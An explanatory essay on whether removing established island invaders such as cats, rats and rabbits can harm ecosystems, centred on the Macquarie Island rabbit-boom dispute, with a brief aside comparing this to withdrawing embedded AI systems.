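# Ecological damage after removing established invaders, and whether withdrawing embedded AI systems could do the same

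## What an established invader is and how its removal can do harm

An established invader is a species that people brought to a place, on purpose or by accident, and that now sustains its own population there and interacts with many other species. Rats, cats, goats and rabbits on oceanic islands are the usual examples. Conservation agencies remove them because they eat or displace native species, some of which live nowhere else, and most completed removals eliminate the animal. But an invader that has lived on an island for decades has prey, competitors and enemies there, and sometimes native species have come to live off it. Removing it changes conditions for all of them, usually as intended. Sometimes the change does harm, and ecologists disagree about how often this happens and how well anyone can predict it.

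### How a species becomes established

Most species that people move around the world never become established invaders. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) merged two older schemes, one popular with botanists and the other with zoologists, into a sequence of four stages: transport, introduction, establishment and spread. A species has to cross barriers to get through each stage. A house plant shipped abroad has crossed the barrier of geography but not the barrier of cultivation. An animal that escapes from a farm has to survive outdoors and then breed.

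Breeding alone does not make a population established, because the population must also sustain itself over several generations. If its long-run average growth rate is negative (a geometric mean *r* below zero, in the notation of Blackburn and colleagues), it dies out even though individuals survive and raise young. The outcome also depends on chance and the number of animals released, so one introduction can fail and a later one of the same species in the same place can succeed, as happened with starlings in New York.

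A species can go through this sequence whether or not it does damage. Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023), in *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, written for the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES, reserve the word "invasive" for species with documented harmful effects. They count more than 37,000 established alien species worldwide and report evidence of harm for more than 3,500 of them. Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of biological invasions*, prefer to define the word by spread, because nobody has assessed the effects of many introduced species and because those effects are often hard to separate from the effects of pollution or habitat change. The term "established invader" avoids this disagreement and covers species such as the black locust, an introduced tree that harms native plants but also stabilises soil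 and supplies nectar.

The case for removal is strongest on islands. According to Roy and colleagues, invasive species contributed to 60 per cent of recorded global extinctions of animals and plants, and 90 per cent of the extinctions in which they were a major cause happened on islands. In the Galápagos, the black rat alone drove two native species of rice rat to extinction.

Rats also do damage indirectly, as Pascoe, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) describe in *Decadal change in seabird‐driven isotopes on islands with differing invasion histories*. Seabirds feed at sea and breed on land, so their droppings and carcasses carry marine nutrients onto the island. When rats eat the eggs and chicks, the colonies shrink, fewer nutrients reach the island, and the soil and plants change. Ecologists call this a trophic cascade, a change at one level of a food web that spreads to levels it did not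 directly affect.

People have been trying to undo such introductions since at least Roman times. According to Haubrock and colleagues, the Romans under Augustus set out to eradicate rabbits from the Balearic Islands after the animals devastated crops and contributed to a famine.

### Eradication, control and the record so far

Eradication means removing every individual of a species from a defined area, whereas control only keeps numbers down. The difference matters in practice because rodents breed fast. In *The LAST Mile*, a study of how to eliminate rodents that survive a poisoning campaign, Birand, Hay and colleagues (2026) note that poison may kill more than 90 per cent of the rodents on an island and still leave enough for the population to return to its old size within weeks to months. Their computer model starts with 11,000 mice on a 125-hectare island. In one sample run, poison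 left 39 mice, and repeated releases of genetically modified males took six years to eliminate them. In another run, poison left 42 mice, and the population survived the releases.

Control therefore has no end date, and Roy and colleagues judge eradication generally cheaper over the long term. An invader under control still eats other species on the island and is eaten by them, though less than before, whereas eradication ends all of its interactions at once, and permanently unless the species returns.

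*The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest count of eradications. It records 1,550 attempts to eradicate introduced vertebrates on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019, and gives a success rate of 88 per cent. Of these attempts, 1,081 had lasting success, 146 failed, and in 167 cases the species later came back. The 88 per cent is the share of lasting successes among those successes and the failures combined. It leaves out the reinvasions and another 156 attempts that fit none of these groups. Lasting successes make up about 70 per cent of all attempts. These figures are often misreported. Pascoe and colleagues, for example, report over 1,500 eradications "successfully completed" on more than 960 islands, but the total of over 1,500 is the number of attempts.

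No newer full count seems to exist. The figures come from Island Conservation's *The Database of Island Invasive Species Eradications (DIISE)*, which covers projects only up to 2019, and Birand and colleagues still used the 88 per cent figure in April 2026. The number of attempts must be somewhat higher by now.

Rats were the target in 53 per cent of the attempts, hoofed animals such as goats in 12 per cent and cats in 8 per cent. The number of projects per year peaked in the mid-2000s, but the area treated each year has kept growing because managers have moved on to larger islands, including some where people live. Those projects cost more and carry more risk.

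"Success" in these statistics means only that the target species is gone, whatever the state of the rest of the island. Pascoe and colleagues point out that monitoring rarely goes beyond confirming this. They went further, measuring a heavy form of nitrogen, which seabirds bring in from the sea, in soil, plants and spiders on eight islands in New Zealand's Cook Strait in 2006 and 2007 and again in 2022. Islands cleared of rodents generally had more of it than islands that still had rats, but less than islands that rodents had never reached. Earlier work had predicted full recovery 28 to 39 years after rodents were eradicated, but the team found no upward trend across islands that were 7 to 32 years past eradication.

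Removal does harm when it leaves some native species or habitat worse off than it was with the invader present. The recovery on the Cook Strait islands was disappointing but not harmful, because the islands were better off by this measure.

### A small food web and four routes to harm

A hypothetical cold, windy island has five species. Two are native: tussock grass, which grows in tall, dense clumps on the slopes, and seabirds, which nest in burrows beneath the grass and fertilise it. Sailors brought the other three: rabbits, which eat the grass, then rats, which eat eggs and chicks, and cats, which eat rabbits, rats and birds. All three have been there for a century. This is a multiply invaded system, a place with two or more established invaders that affect one another. Managers could reasonably hope to clear the island of any one of them, since Spatz and colleagues give success rates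 of 87 per cent for cats, 88 for rats and 91 for rabbits and hares. The effects of the removal depend a good deal on which species they choose.

Suppose they remove the cats. If the cats were keeping rabbits scarce, rabbit numbers climb. This is prey release, the growth of a prey population after its predator has gone. More rabbits eat more tussock, so removing the cats indirectly harms the plants. The result may be overshoot, in which the rabbits multiply beyond what the grass can support and then starve, leaving bare slopes and exposed burrows. But if food, disease or weather sets the number of rabbits, killing cats changes little. Whether cats limited the rabbits is roughly what ecologists dispute about Macquarie Island in the Southern Ocean, where rabbits stripped the vegetation after managers had killed the last feral cats.

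Prey release is also how eradication does good, as when it allows seabirds to increase. It does harm when the prey that multiplies is itself destructive, which on an island often means another invader. Something similar can happen without any eradication. On Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, introduced yellow crazy ants caused a decline in the native red crabs, and the introduced giant African land snail then multiplied rapidly. Roy and colleagues rate the evidence for that sequence as well established, so there is little doubt that an introduced species can stay at low numbers until something removes whatever was suppressing it.

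Killing the cats also protects the rats they preyed on. When a larger predator disappears, a smaller predator that it suppressed may become more numerous or more active, which is called mesopredator release. On the imaginary island, it means more rats in the burrows, or bolder ones. The seabirds no longer lose adults to cats, but they lose more eggs and chicks to rats. Whether they benefit overall depends on how many birds and rats each cat used to kill and how many eggs those rats would have eaten. Ecologists have modeled this balance with equations.

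Suppose the managers start with the rabbits instead. Removing them can endanger the seabirds, even though rabbits eat only plants. Rabbits were the cats' staple food, and they supported more cats than the birds and rats could have fed alone. With the rabbits gone, the surplus cats turn to seabirds. The cats should eventually decline as they run short of food, so the increased predation may be brief, but it can still do lasting damage. Seabirds live long and breed slowly, so a colony that loses many adults in a few seasons will be slow to replace them. The same thing can happen with a native predator that has grown used to eating an invader.

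Removing an invader can also harm dependent species, which are natives that now get food, shelter or another service from it. This can happen even if no predator changes its diet or numbers. For example, a native hawk on the island might once have hunted native land birds, but rats and cats wiped them out long ago, and the hawk now raises its young on rabbits. A small native herb might survive only where rabbits keep the turf short. If the rabbits are removed, the tussock recovers, but the hawk starves and the taller grass shades out the herb. The hawk, at least, can't go back to living as it did, because its old prey no longer exists.

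### The framework of Zavaleta, Hobbs and Mooney

*Viewing invasive species removal in a whole-ecosystem context* (Zavaleta, Hobbs and Mooney, 2001) set out this way of thinking and proposed two ways to look at an island before removing anything from it. Managers can draw the food web to show who eats whom, and they can list the functional roles each species plays, such as grazing, pollinating or giving shelter. The food web shows prey release, mesopredator release, the switch to native prey and the hawk's reliance on rabbits, but the herb that needs short turf appears only on the list of roles.

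Zavaleta and colleagues expected unwanted side effects to become more likely as the number of interacting invaders rises. If cats had been the only invader on the imaginary island, removing them would have freed only the seabirds from predation. The researchers also expected side effects to be more likely late in an invasion, when the newcomers have eliminated native species and taken over their roles. Both conditions tend to worsen with time, so an invader that managers might have removed early with few complications can cause more problems if they remove it fifty years later.

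They still supported eradication, but as part of a wider process of assessment and restoration. On the island of five species, managers would find out what the rabbits and rats are likely to do before shooting any cats, and plan what else the island will need once the cats are gone.

The framework is limited because a diagram of who eats whom shows where trouble could arise but not how much. Cats eat rabbits on many islands, and the arrow from rabbit to cat looks the same whether cats kill 5 per cent of the rabbits each year or 60 per cent. To predict a rabbit boom, researchers have to measure the strength of that link, preferably on the island in question and before the cats are removed.

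### Harm that comes from the method

Eradication can also harm native species directly. Poison was the main method in 520 of the 545 successful rat eradications that Spatz and colleagues recorded, and the bait can kill native birds that eat it and scavengers that feed on the carcasses. Managers know about this risk and plan for it. The risk varies with the technique and has little to do with how long the invader has lived there or what depends on it. Trapping, the main method in 43 of the 80 successful cat eradications, leaves no toxic carcasses.

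To separate the two kinds of harm, an ecologist can ask what would happen if every rat on the island vanished overnight, with no bait laid. Any damage that would still follow comes from the loss of the rat, and it can continue for as long as the rat stays away. The rest comes from the poison, and new deaths stop once the bait and the carcasses have gone. This distinction is harder to make in the field, because both causes can be present in the first year or two. If hawks that ate rabbits become scarce after a poisoning campaign, they may have eaten poisoned meat or run out of rabbits, and an ecologist can't determine which from a count of hawks. A slow-breeding bird may also take years to recover from poisoning, so a long slump in its numbers does not prove that the loss of the invader caused it.

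People who think about AI ask the same question about embedded AI systems, meaning systems that do ongoing work that people, organisations or other software rely on. When such a system acts on its own and others have adjusted to what it does, its withdrawal through shutdown, ban, retirement or outage might do damage that nobody would predict from studying the system in isolation.

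## Three views of the danger

Few ecologists deny that removing an established invader can backfire. Ecologists disagree about how much weight an agency should give this risk when it decides whether to clear an island of cats, and what to do about the other invaders there. Some want a study of the whole food web before any removal. Others think that indirect damage is uncommon and usually temporary, and that critics of eradication overlook the harm an invader does every year it stays. A third group objects to how managers choose their targets, because some invaders now play useful roles in their ecosystems.

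### Assessing the whole system first

*Mammal invaders on islands* (Courchamp, Chapuis and Pascal, 2003) reviews what rats, cats, goats, rabbits and pigs do to islands and what happens when people control them. In many cases native species recover quickly once the invader is gone. In others the damage remains, and managers have to do more, such as reintroducing lost species. Courchamp and his co-authors also warned that suddenly removing an invader can upset the ecosystem again and do further or greater damage. They suspected that this "may be widespread", but did not base that on a count of cases.

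They still held that controlling the invader is almost always the best response, and that eradication is better than repeated culling. But they thought it hard to predict what would follow the loss of an important species, such as a top predator, so they asked for careful study beforehand and long monitoring afterwards.

An invader may be suppressing a species that nobody has noticed, so a list of known pests is not enough for planning an eradication. Caut, Angulo and Courchamp (2008), in *Avoiding surprise effects on Surprise Island*, call the rapid increase of such a species after an eradication the "surprise effect". They spent several years studying the ship rats' place in the food web of Surprise Island, a Pacific atoll in New Caledonia, and adapted the eradication plan to what they learned. They consider this the only way to prevent such surprises.

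The best-known example for this argument is Macquarie Island. In *Indirect Effects of Invasive Species Removal Devastate World Heritage Island*, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009) blamed the loss of the cats for the rabbit boom and the damage to the vegetation. The rabbits multiplied even though the managers had removed the cats as part of an integrated pest plan and were already using a virus against the rabbits. The team concluded that agencies must plan explicitly for indirect effects or pay for them later, and put the cost of further work on Macquarie at more than AU$24 million. In innovations-report's *While the cat's away*, Bergstrom said that indirect effects like these can cancel the direct benefits of removing the target species. According to a University of Waikato blog post on the team's findings, funding makes the problem worse because agencies often pay for pest control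 one year and one step at a time. An agency might then have money to kill the cats but none, for several years, to deal with the rabbits.

The best reason for studying first is that an agency can postpone an eradication but can't undo one, short of putting the invader back.

### The harm of leaving an invader in place

Dowding, Murphy and colleagues answered Bergstrom's team the same year in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*. The group included staff of Tasmania's parks service and New Zealand's Department of Conservation. They accepted that eradicating one pest from a system with several invasive species can have unforeseen and damaging effects, but denied that anyone had shown this on Macquarie. They attributed the rabbit boom to some combination of four causes, one of which was the loss of the cats. They also pointed out that the vegetation had recovered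 from rabbit damage before. By 2009 rabbit numbers seemed to be falling again, even though the cats were gone.

Dowding and colleagues also asked what the managers could have done instead. When cat eradication became necessary, nobody had a method for eradicating rabbits or rodents from an island as large as Macquarie, so the managers could remove the cats or leave them, but couldn't remove all the invaders together. In the early 1970s, cats were estimated to kill 60,000 burrowing seabirds there each year, and Dowding and colleagues report that seabirds benefited quickly from the eradication.

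A photograph of a bare hillside shows what happened after the cats were removed, but not how many birds would have died if they had stayed. To judge the eradication fairly, an ecologist has to compare the island with how it would have been over the same years with cats still on it. The comparison also has to include the harm caused by delay, since cats keep killing birds during each year of preliminary study.

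Removing an invader can also have indirect benefits. On Hawadax Island, in Alaska's Aleutian chain, Norway rats suppressed the shorebirds that eat invertebrates on the rocks, so the invertebrates multiplied and seaweed became scarce. According to *Indirect effects of invasive rat removal result in recovery*, published in 2021, eradicating the rats reversed this trophic cascade. Eleven years later, the shore had fewer invertebrates and more seaweed, and had come to resemble those of rat-free islands.

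Hawadax is good evidence that a food web can recover within about a decade, but it is one island, and the chain of species there was short. Temporary damage can also last long enough to drive a species extinct. If a plant grows on only one island, a few years of heavy grazing by rabbits might eliminate it before the rabbits decline, and the later return of other vegetation would not bring it back.

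### Judging an invader by what it does

In *Don't judge species on their origins* (*Nature*, 2011), Davis and 18 other ecologists asked conservationists to worry less about whether a species is native and more about whether it helps or harms biodiversity, human health, ecological services and the economy. They argued that origin is a poor guide to these effects. The mountain pine beetle, then suspected of killing more trees than any other insect in North America, is native there.

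One of their examples was tamarisk, a group of shrubs from Eurasia and Africa that Americans planted in dry country for ornament and shade. When water ran short in the 1930s, people blamed tamarisks for using too much of it, and in 1942 a campaign began to clear them with herbicides and bulldozers. The campaign was still going some 70 years later, and Congress authorised $80 million for it between 2005 and 2009 alone. But ecologists have since found that tamarisks use water at about the same rate as comparable native plants. An endangered bird, the southwestern willow flycatcher, now prefers to nest in them, so clearing the shrubs could harm a species the law protects.

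Honeysuckle has a similar history. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Department of Agriculture introduced several foreign honeysuckles to reclaim land and improve habitat for birds. In the 1990s it declared many of the same species harmful and banned their sale in more than 25 states. Davis and his co-authors cite data from Pennsylvania showing more native bird species where there is more honeysuckle. This correlation may exist only because birds and honeysuckle favour the same places.

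Schlaepfer, Sax and Olden made a broader case the same year in *The potential conservation value of non-native species*. They argued that an introduced species can fill the role of a lost native one that shaped the habitat for other species. They also expected introduced species to cope better than natives with changes in climate and land use, and thought that some might eventually evolve into new species. They proposed that managers leave alone any introduced species whose net effect is positive and treat it as a resource for conservation.

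Judging an established invader by its function gives managers more choices than eradicating or neglecting it. They could keep it, find a substitute for the service it provides before removing it, or phase it out slowly enough for other species to adjust. With tamarisk, that might mean planting native willows and cutting the tamarisk only as the willows grow. But Davis and his co-authors note that tamarisks survive under common water-management regimes that kill native trees, so the willows might die unless someone also changed how the river's water is managed.

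Davis and his co-authors did not oppose controlling serious pests. They acknowledged that avian malaria, probably brought in with introduced birds, had wiped out more than half of Hawaii's native bird species. They said that invaders do not threaten most species in most places with extinction, and that the main exception is predators and diseases on islands and in lakes. Rats and cats on seabird islands fall within that exception, so the paper's argument is stronger for plants like tamarisk than for most of the animals that agencies eradicate from islands.

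### The reply from 141 scientists and what followed

*Nature* printed the main reply, *Non-natives* (Simberloff 2011), a month later. Simberloff wrote it on behalf of 141 signatories, who accused Davis's group of attacking "two straw men". They said that most conservation biologists oppose only the introduced species that do damage, and already set priorities by impact because they lack the resources to do otherwise. They added that conservation biologists also recognize the benefits of introduced species such as wheat, which nobody tries to eradicate. Two of the three ecologists who had urged managers in a 2001 framework to look at whole ecosystems took opposite sides in the dispute. Hobbs co-wrote Davis's article, and Mooney signed the reply.

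The two groups also cited the Galápagos in support of opposite arguments. Davis and his co-authors wrote that only 4 of 30 planned plant eradications there since 1996 had succeeded. Simberloff and his co-signatories answered that managers had eradicated 27 invasive species from the islands. Both figures can be right, since the first is a success rate for plants and the second counts successes but not failures. Together they suggest that eradication can work there but is difficult for plants. They don't measure whether a successful removal does harm.

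The signatories' most substantial objection was that an introduced species can seem harmless for decades and then spread, as the Brazilian pepper shrub did in Florida. Their source was a chapter by John Ewel, one of Davis's co-authors. In a letter printed with Simberloff's, Manuel Lerdau and Jacob Wickham added that studies of a species' effects can take years, whereas control is easier and cheaper soon after someone detects it. This is a strong reason to act early against a new arrival, but a weaker reason to act against an invader that has lived on an island for a century, because the chance to act early has gone and most of its effects have had time to appear.

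Simberloff also joined Vitule, Freire and colleagues in answering Schlaepfer, Sax and Olden in 2012. In *Revisiting the Potential Conservation Value of Non-Native Species*, they argued that any abundant invader will probably benefit some native species, because it gives them something to eat or live in, but that such benefits are often short-lived. They gave the example of ship rats in New Zealand, which now pollinate some native plants but had helped to eliminate the plants' original pollinators, so their overall effect was still harmful. That is enough to conclude that the rats should never have come, but a manager deciding about an established invader needs to know what would happen if it were removed now, which in this case includes what would happen to the plants.

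Vitule and colleagues also doubted that anyone could calculate a species' net effect. People introduced kokanee salmon to Flathead Lake in Montana in the early twentieth century, and about fifty years later they put opossum shrimp into nearby waters as food for the salmon. By 1981 the shrimp had drifted into the lake, where they ate the tiny animals that the salmon fed on. The salmon declined, and the number of bald eagles at one monitored site fell from 639 to 25.

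Vitule and colleagues used this case to show how unpredictable introductions are, but it also supports the other two views. The eagles had been feeding on an introduced fish and left or died when it became scarce, so native animals can come to rely on an invader. And if ecologists can't foresee the effects of adding a shrimp to a lake, they may not foresee the effects of removing cats from an island.

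In Brown University's *Non-native species aren't the boogie man* (2022), Sax said that scientists had to document the benefits of introduced species explicitly before anyone could weigh them against the costs. *The EICAT+ framework enables classification of positive impacts of alien taxa*, from the same year, offers a way to document benefits to native biodiversity. It cites a review of 87 introduced marine species or groups with large effects, of which 63 did both harm and good. Such a classification can also help those who want to assess the risks of eradication first, because it shows managers what they might lose by controlling an invader.

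By December 2025, Olden and Martin Nuñez, a co-author of the 2012 rebuttal, had both co-authored a review in which Haubrock and colleagues accept that harm and benefit often come from the same species. For example, two introduced spinefoot fishes have turned Mediterranean seaweed forests into bare rock, yet they rank first by weight and value in Cyprus's catch. They also call any judgement of what counts as a "significant" impact inherently subjective. A fisher and a diver could agree on all the facts about the spinefoots and still disagree about whether to remove them.

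### Common ground and five disputed questions

All three groups accept that some invaders do severe damage and that agencies should control them. None of them claims that an invader affects only the species it eats. They disagree partly about who should bear the burden of proof. Courchamp and Bergstrom want an agency to show that it has considered the indirect effects before it removes anything. Davis wants evidence that a species does harm before anyone spends money fighting it. Vitule and colleagues put the burden on people who want to introduce a species, and fear that talk of benefits will encourage them. Field data can help answer five questions of fact, though they can't decide who should bear the burden of proof.

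1. Did removing the cats cause the damage on Macquarie Island? Bergstrom and colleagues say that it did, while Dowding and colleagues treat it as one possible contributor among four. If the rabbits would have multiplied anyway, the case for prior assessment loses its most famous example, though the mechanism could still operate elsewhere.

2. How strong is release? Prior assessment matters most where predation, and not food or disease, is what keeps a destructive species scarce.

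3. How far do native species depend on invaders? A bird that nests in tamarisk may do just as well in willow, or there may be no willow left. The answer determines whether a manager needs to provide a substitute before removing the invader.

4. How often does removal do harm? Courchamp and colleagues suspected that further damage might be widespread, and defenders of eradication regard it as uncommon. A reliable rate would require monitoring of other species after many eradications, including the uneventful ones that nobody has a reason to write about.

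5. Can managers foresee the harm and prevent it? The work on Surprise Island assumes that a few years of study can identify the main risks. If it can, the delay may be worth the birds that die in the meantime. If surprises are common even in well-studied systems, as Vitule and colleagues maintain, managers might do better to start sooner and keep money and staff ready for whatever multiplies.

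## Did removing the cats cause the rabbit boom on Macquarie Island?

Removing the cats from Macquarie Island probably contributed to the rabbit boom that followed, but is unlikely to have caused it alone. A virus that had kept rabbits scarce for twenty years was running out just as managers killed the last cats. The two events came so close together that the rabbit counts can't show how much each contributed.

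### Cats, rabbits and a virus

Macquarie Island is 34 km long and about 5 km wide, and lies about 1,500 km south-east of Tasmania. Its steep coastal slopes rise to a cold, windy plateau. The tall tussock grass and large-leaved herbs that grow on the slopes evolved without grazing mammals.

Sealers discovered the island in 1810. Cats had arrived by about 1820, and sealing gangs brought rabbits for food in 1878. Two years later a visitor saw "swarms" of rabbits at the northern end, as Kirkpatrick (2009) recounts in *The importance of integrating science and management*. In the early 1950s a researcher named Taylor watched rabbits strip one small area of slope completely, then move on to the next. By 1960 the damage was so bad that two other researchers, Costin and Moore, predicted the end of the island's grassland.

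Managers tried to control the rabbits with poisoned oats in the early 1960s, with little success. In 1966 they released the Myxoma virus, which causes the rabbit disease myxomatosis, but it did not become established, presumably because the island had no insect to carry it. They then spent ten years spreading the European rabbit flea, and released a different strain of the virus in December 1978. This history comes from *Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore to quantify the impact* (Terauds, Doube and colleagues, 2014), the most detailed study of the island's rabbit numbers.

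This time the virus worked, and rabbits fell from about 130,000 in 1978 to fewer than 20,000 in the 1980s, according to estimates used at the time. The Australian Antarctic Division, which runs the island's research station, says the vegetation recovered substantially within 8 to 10 years.

But the cats now had fewer rabbits to eat and turned to seabirds. The number of burrow-nesting seabird colonies fell by almost half in the 1980s, according to *Cats, rabbits, birds, and viruses, oh my!*, a mathematical model of the island by a student, Soucy. The cats were already killing an estimated 60,000 birds a year before the virus. An eradication programme began in 1985 and intensified in 1998 with federal money. Hunters killed the last cat in 2000, though some papers give 2001. The managers removed the cats partly because controlling the rabbits had led the cats to eat more seabirds.

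Rabbit numbers then rose quickly. The ecologist Bradshaw (2004) had known the island since 1999 and was used to seeing rabbits there, but on a later visit he found stands of tussock reduced to dirty, dried clumps with tunnels through them. Erosion followed on the steepest ground, and one landslide killed hundreds of king penguins.

### What Bergstrom and colleagues measured

Bergstrom and colleagues used vegetation plots and satellite images to measure the damage, and population estimates to trace its cause. Bergstrom told innovations-report that by 2007 nearly 40 per cent of the island had changed and almost 20 per cent had changed moderately or severely. In places, rabbits had turned complex vegetation into short lawns or bare ground.

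Nobody disputes that rabbits caused this damage. In 1975 the biologist Geof Copson fenced rabbits out of a plot. By 2009 the Macquarie Island cabbage, a large-leaved herb, was dominant inside the fence and absent outside it. Kirkpatrick thinks such plots leave no reasonable doubt about the effect of grazing.

Bergstrom's team fitted statistical models relating rabbit numbers to cats, the virus and the weather, with cats and the virus each recorded only as present or absent. Over all 33 years of counts, from 1974 to 2006, the virus and rainfall predicted rabbit numbers best. Cats became a significant predictor only in a second set of models, which left out the years before the virus and treated the virus as a constant. The team still concluded that the return of the rabbits "can be clearly ascribed to the removal of cats".

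They held the virus constant because they had no counts from a period with neither cats nor virus, which they would have needed to measure how the two worked together. They also wanted to know what removing cats did while the virus was in use. But a model that holds the virus constant can't detect the effect of the virus failing.

The team also drew evidence from the cats' diet. They calculated that the cats could have eaten between 4,000 and 13,700 rabbits, which was most or all of the rabbits on the island according to the population estimates they used.

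### The objections

Dowding and colleagues argued that the virus had not been steady. Managers had to release it almost every year because conditions on the island did not suit it. From early 1999 to late 2000 they could get no new stock, so they concentrated on the places where rabbits were doing the most harm. The manufacturer made its last batch in October 2000, which expired in April 2002. Managers used that batch over smaller and smaller areas until it ran out in 2006.

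The virus may also have been losing its effect. In 2004, blood samples from live rabbits showed that many carried antibodies to the virus, so they had survived infection. Dowding's group did not claim this proved resistance, but myxomatosis has become less effective in other countries. Bergstrom's team had cited the many rabbit carcasses seen in April 2007 as evidence that the virus was still killing rabbits. Both observations can be right, since a weakened virus can kill many rabbits without stopping a large population from growing.

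The rabbits also had plenty to eat after two decades of regrowth. Autumns were warmer than average in four of the six years after 2001, which may have helped more young rabbits survive.

The island's history also suggests that cats alone could not control rabbits. Rabbits established themselves even though cats had already lived there for about 60 years. Rabbit numbers peaked around 1950, 1965 and 1977, when nobody was managing the cats. The biologists Brothers and Bone, whom Kirkpatrick quotes, called it "erroneous" to think that the cat eradication had set off the boom. They pointed out that the island had only ever been known to hold about 250 cats.

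Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues replied in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited* that cats had far more seabirds to eat when the rabbits arrived. By 1997 seabirds were scarce and rabbits were the cats' only dominant food, so cats might have limited rabbits in the 1990s even though they had failed to in the 1880s. This is a fair answer for the nineteenth century but a weaker one for the boom of 1977, because by then cats were already the main predator and rabbits were already a large part of their diet.

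Dowding's group proposed a version of this idea themselves. Research in dry parts of Australia had found that predators can keep a small rabbit population down but lose control once it passes a certain size. The virus may have made Macquarie's rabbits scarce enough for cats to keep them that way. If so, the cats mattered a good deal in the 1990s, but only because the virus had already caused most of the decline in rabbits. The group said there was no evidence for or against this.

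They also objected that the diet calculation left out births. In the 1974–75 breeding season each breeding female produced an average of 19.3 young, so 2,000 females could produce almost 40,000 in a year, far more than the cats could eat. But most of these young die early, and Soucy cites first-year losses of up to 90 per cent among wild rabbits. At that rate, fewer than 4,000 of the 40,000 would survive, and the cats might have eaten that many. The cats' effect then depends on whether they killed rabbits that would otherwise have lived or ones that cold, hunger or disease would have killed. The diet data don't show which, so they give neither side much support.

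### How large was the virus effect?

The reply contained a new analysis that tried to meet the objection about the virus. Tasmania's parks service had supplied yearly counts of "hits", meaning live rabbits that staff had shot with air-gun pellets soaked in the virus. Bergstrom and colleagues used these counts for 1991 to 2006 in place of the old present-or-absent variable. With one set of rabbit estimates, their best model was:

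log₁₀(rabbits) = constant + 0.165 × (cats absent) − 0.00034 × (virus hits)

"Cats absent" is 1 in years without cats and 0 in other years. Both effects were statistically significant (P = 0.004 for cats and 0.033 for the virus). The team called the virus effect small and estimated that losing the cats added about 20,000 rabbits. With a second, higher set of rabbit estimates, the cat coefficient rose to 0.248, or about 40,000 rabbits, and the virus effect was no longer significant (P = 0.11).

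The virus effect looks small mainly because of the units. The coefficient of −0.00034 is the effect of shooting one rabbit with a virus pellet, while 0.165 is the effect of losing every cat on the island. The equation predicts the base-10 logarithm of rabbit numbers, so its effects multiply. Losing the cats multiplies rabbit numbers by 10^0.165, or about 1.5. Hitting 1,000 fewer rabbits with virus pellets multiplies rabbit numbers by 10^0.34, or about 2.2. About 485 fewer hits would have the same effect as losing all the cats.

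Changes of that size are plausible. The scale on the team's chart of yearly hits runs to 1,600, so staff must have infected hundreds of rabbits in at least some years, and perhaps well over 1,000. With the higher rabbit estimates, the same calculation gives a factor of about 1.8 for the cats and 2.5 for 1,000 hits, though the virus figure is less certain. By the team's equations, the virus could have mattered as much as the cats or more.

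The analysis also cannot easily separate the effect of the cats from that of the virus. The last batch of virus expired in 2002, but staff kept shooting rabbits with the old stock, so the team set the number of hits to 1 for each year from 2003 to 2006 as a concession to Dowding's group. There were no cats in any of those four years. The model therefore had many years with both cats and virus, four years with no cats and almost no virus, and only 2001 and 2002, or at most 2000 to 2002, with no cats and virus that was still in date.

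Those few years give Bergstrom's team some support. After a drop in 2000, the yearly number of hits was generally as high as before or higher, and rabbits increased anyway. But staff were working over a smaller area, so the same number of hits may have protected less of the island. The model also represents the loss of the cats with a variable that changes once, in about 2000. Other things changed at about that time, including the regrown vegetation, the warmer autumns and any resistance to the virus, so the model's estimate of the effect of losing the cats may include some of their effects.

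The best-fitting models were not clearly better than the alternatives. Their Akaike weights, which measure each model's support relative to the others tested on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.53 and 0.39. Rabbit numbers in one year also depend heavily on numbers the year before, so the 16 yearly estimates provide less information than 16 independent estimates would.

Cats and the virus may also have affected each other. Rabbits with myxomatosis go blind but stay active, and Dowding and colleagues suggested that cats killed some that would have recovered. In that case the virus would have become less effective once the cats were gone. Soucy found a reason to expect the opposite. With a fixed number of cats, his model gives the number of rabbits that one infected rabbit would go on to infect in a healthy population as:

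R₀ = βK(1 − p_S C/α) / (p_I C + μ_I)

Here *C* is the number of cats, *K* is the number of rabbits the island can support, *α* is how fast rabbits breed, and *β* is how readily they infect one another. Cats kill healthy rabbits at rate *p*_S and infected ones at rate *p*_I, and *μ*_I is the death rate from the disease. More cats make the top of the fraction smaller, because fewer healthy rabbits are left to catch the disease, and the bottom larger, because cats kill sick rabbits before they can pass it on. Removing the cats should therefore have helped the virus spread, as long as managers still had an effective virus to release. It isn't clear which of these effects was larger on Macquarie, but either would make it wrong to explain the boom by adding up separate contributions from the loss of cats and the loss of the virus.

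### What the longer rabbit record adds

Terauds and colleagues re-estimated the rabbit population for 1974 to 2011. The group had links to both sides. One member, Keith Springer, had co-written Dowding's paper, and Bergstrom commented on an early draft of the group's paper.

Their figures come from monthly counts in marked areas of two hectares, eight of them until 2004 and fifteen from 2005. An observer on higher ground scanned each area with binoculars for about 15 minutes and recorded the live rabbits. To find out how many rabbits observers missed, the researchers made 51 counts with both binoculars and a thermal camera, and found that they had to multiply a binocular count by about 2.3. They applied this correction to the whole series, scaled the counts up by vegetation type and smoothed out gaps and seasonal swings.

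The resulting population estimates are much higher than earlier ones. Rabbits peaked at about 355,000 in June 1977, fell to between 20,000 and 30,000 after the virus arrived, and peaked again at about 222,000 in 2005. The paper is inconsistent about how fast the population grew the second time. It gives a rate of about 20 per cent a year from 2000 to 2005, which would multiply the population by 2.5, but also reports a fivefold increase from 2001 to 2006, which would need about 38 per cent a year.

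These totals are uncertain for other reasons too. The thermal camera counts date from 2010 and 2011, when rabbits had already eaten much of the cover. Observers may have missed a larger share of the rabbits in the tall vegetation of the 1990s, which would mean the population then was higher than the counts suggest. The seven areas added in 2005 were mostly near the coast, where rabbits had multiplied most. Dowding's group had already pointed out that in the original areas alone, rabbit numbers in 2005 and 2006 were only about half those of 1978.

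But the general pattern is clear enough to compare periods with and without cats and virus:

| Period | Cats | Virus | Rabbits, as estimated by Terauds and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1978 | Present | None until December 1978 | Peak of about 355,000 |
| 1979 to mid-1990s | Present | Released almost every year | Fell to 20,000–30,000 |
| Late 1990s to 2000 | Being killed off | In short supply from 1999 | Rising slowly, then faster |
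| 2001–2002 | None | In date, used over a smaller area | Rising fast |
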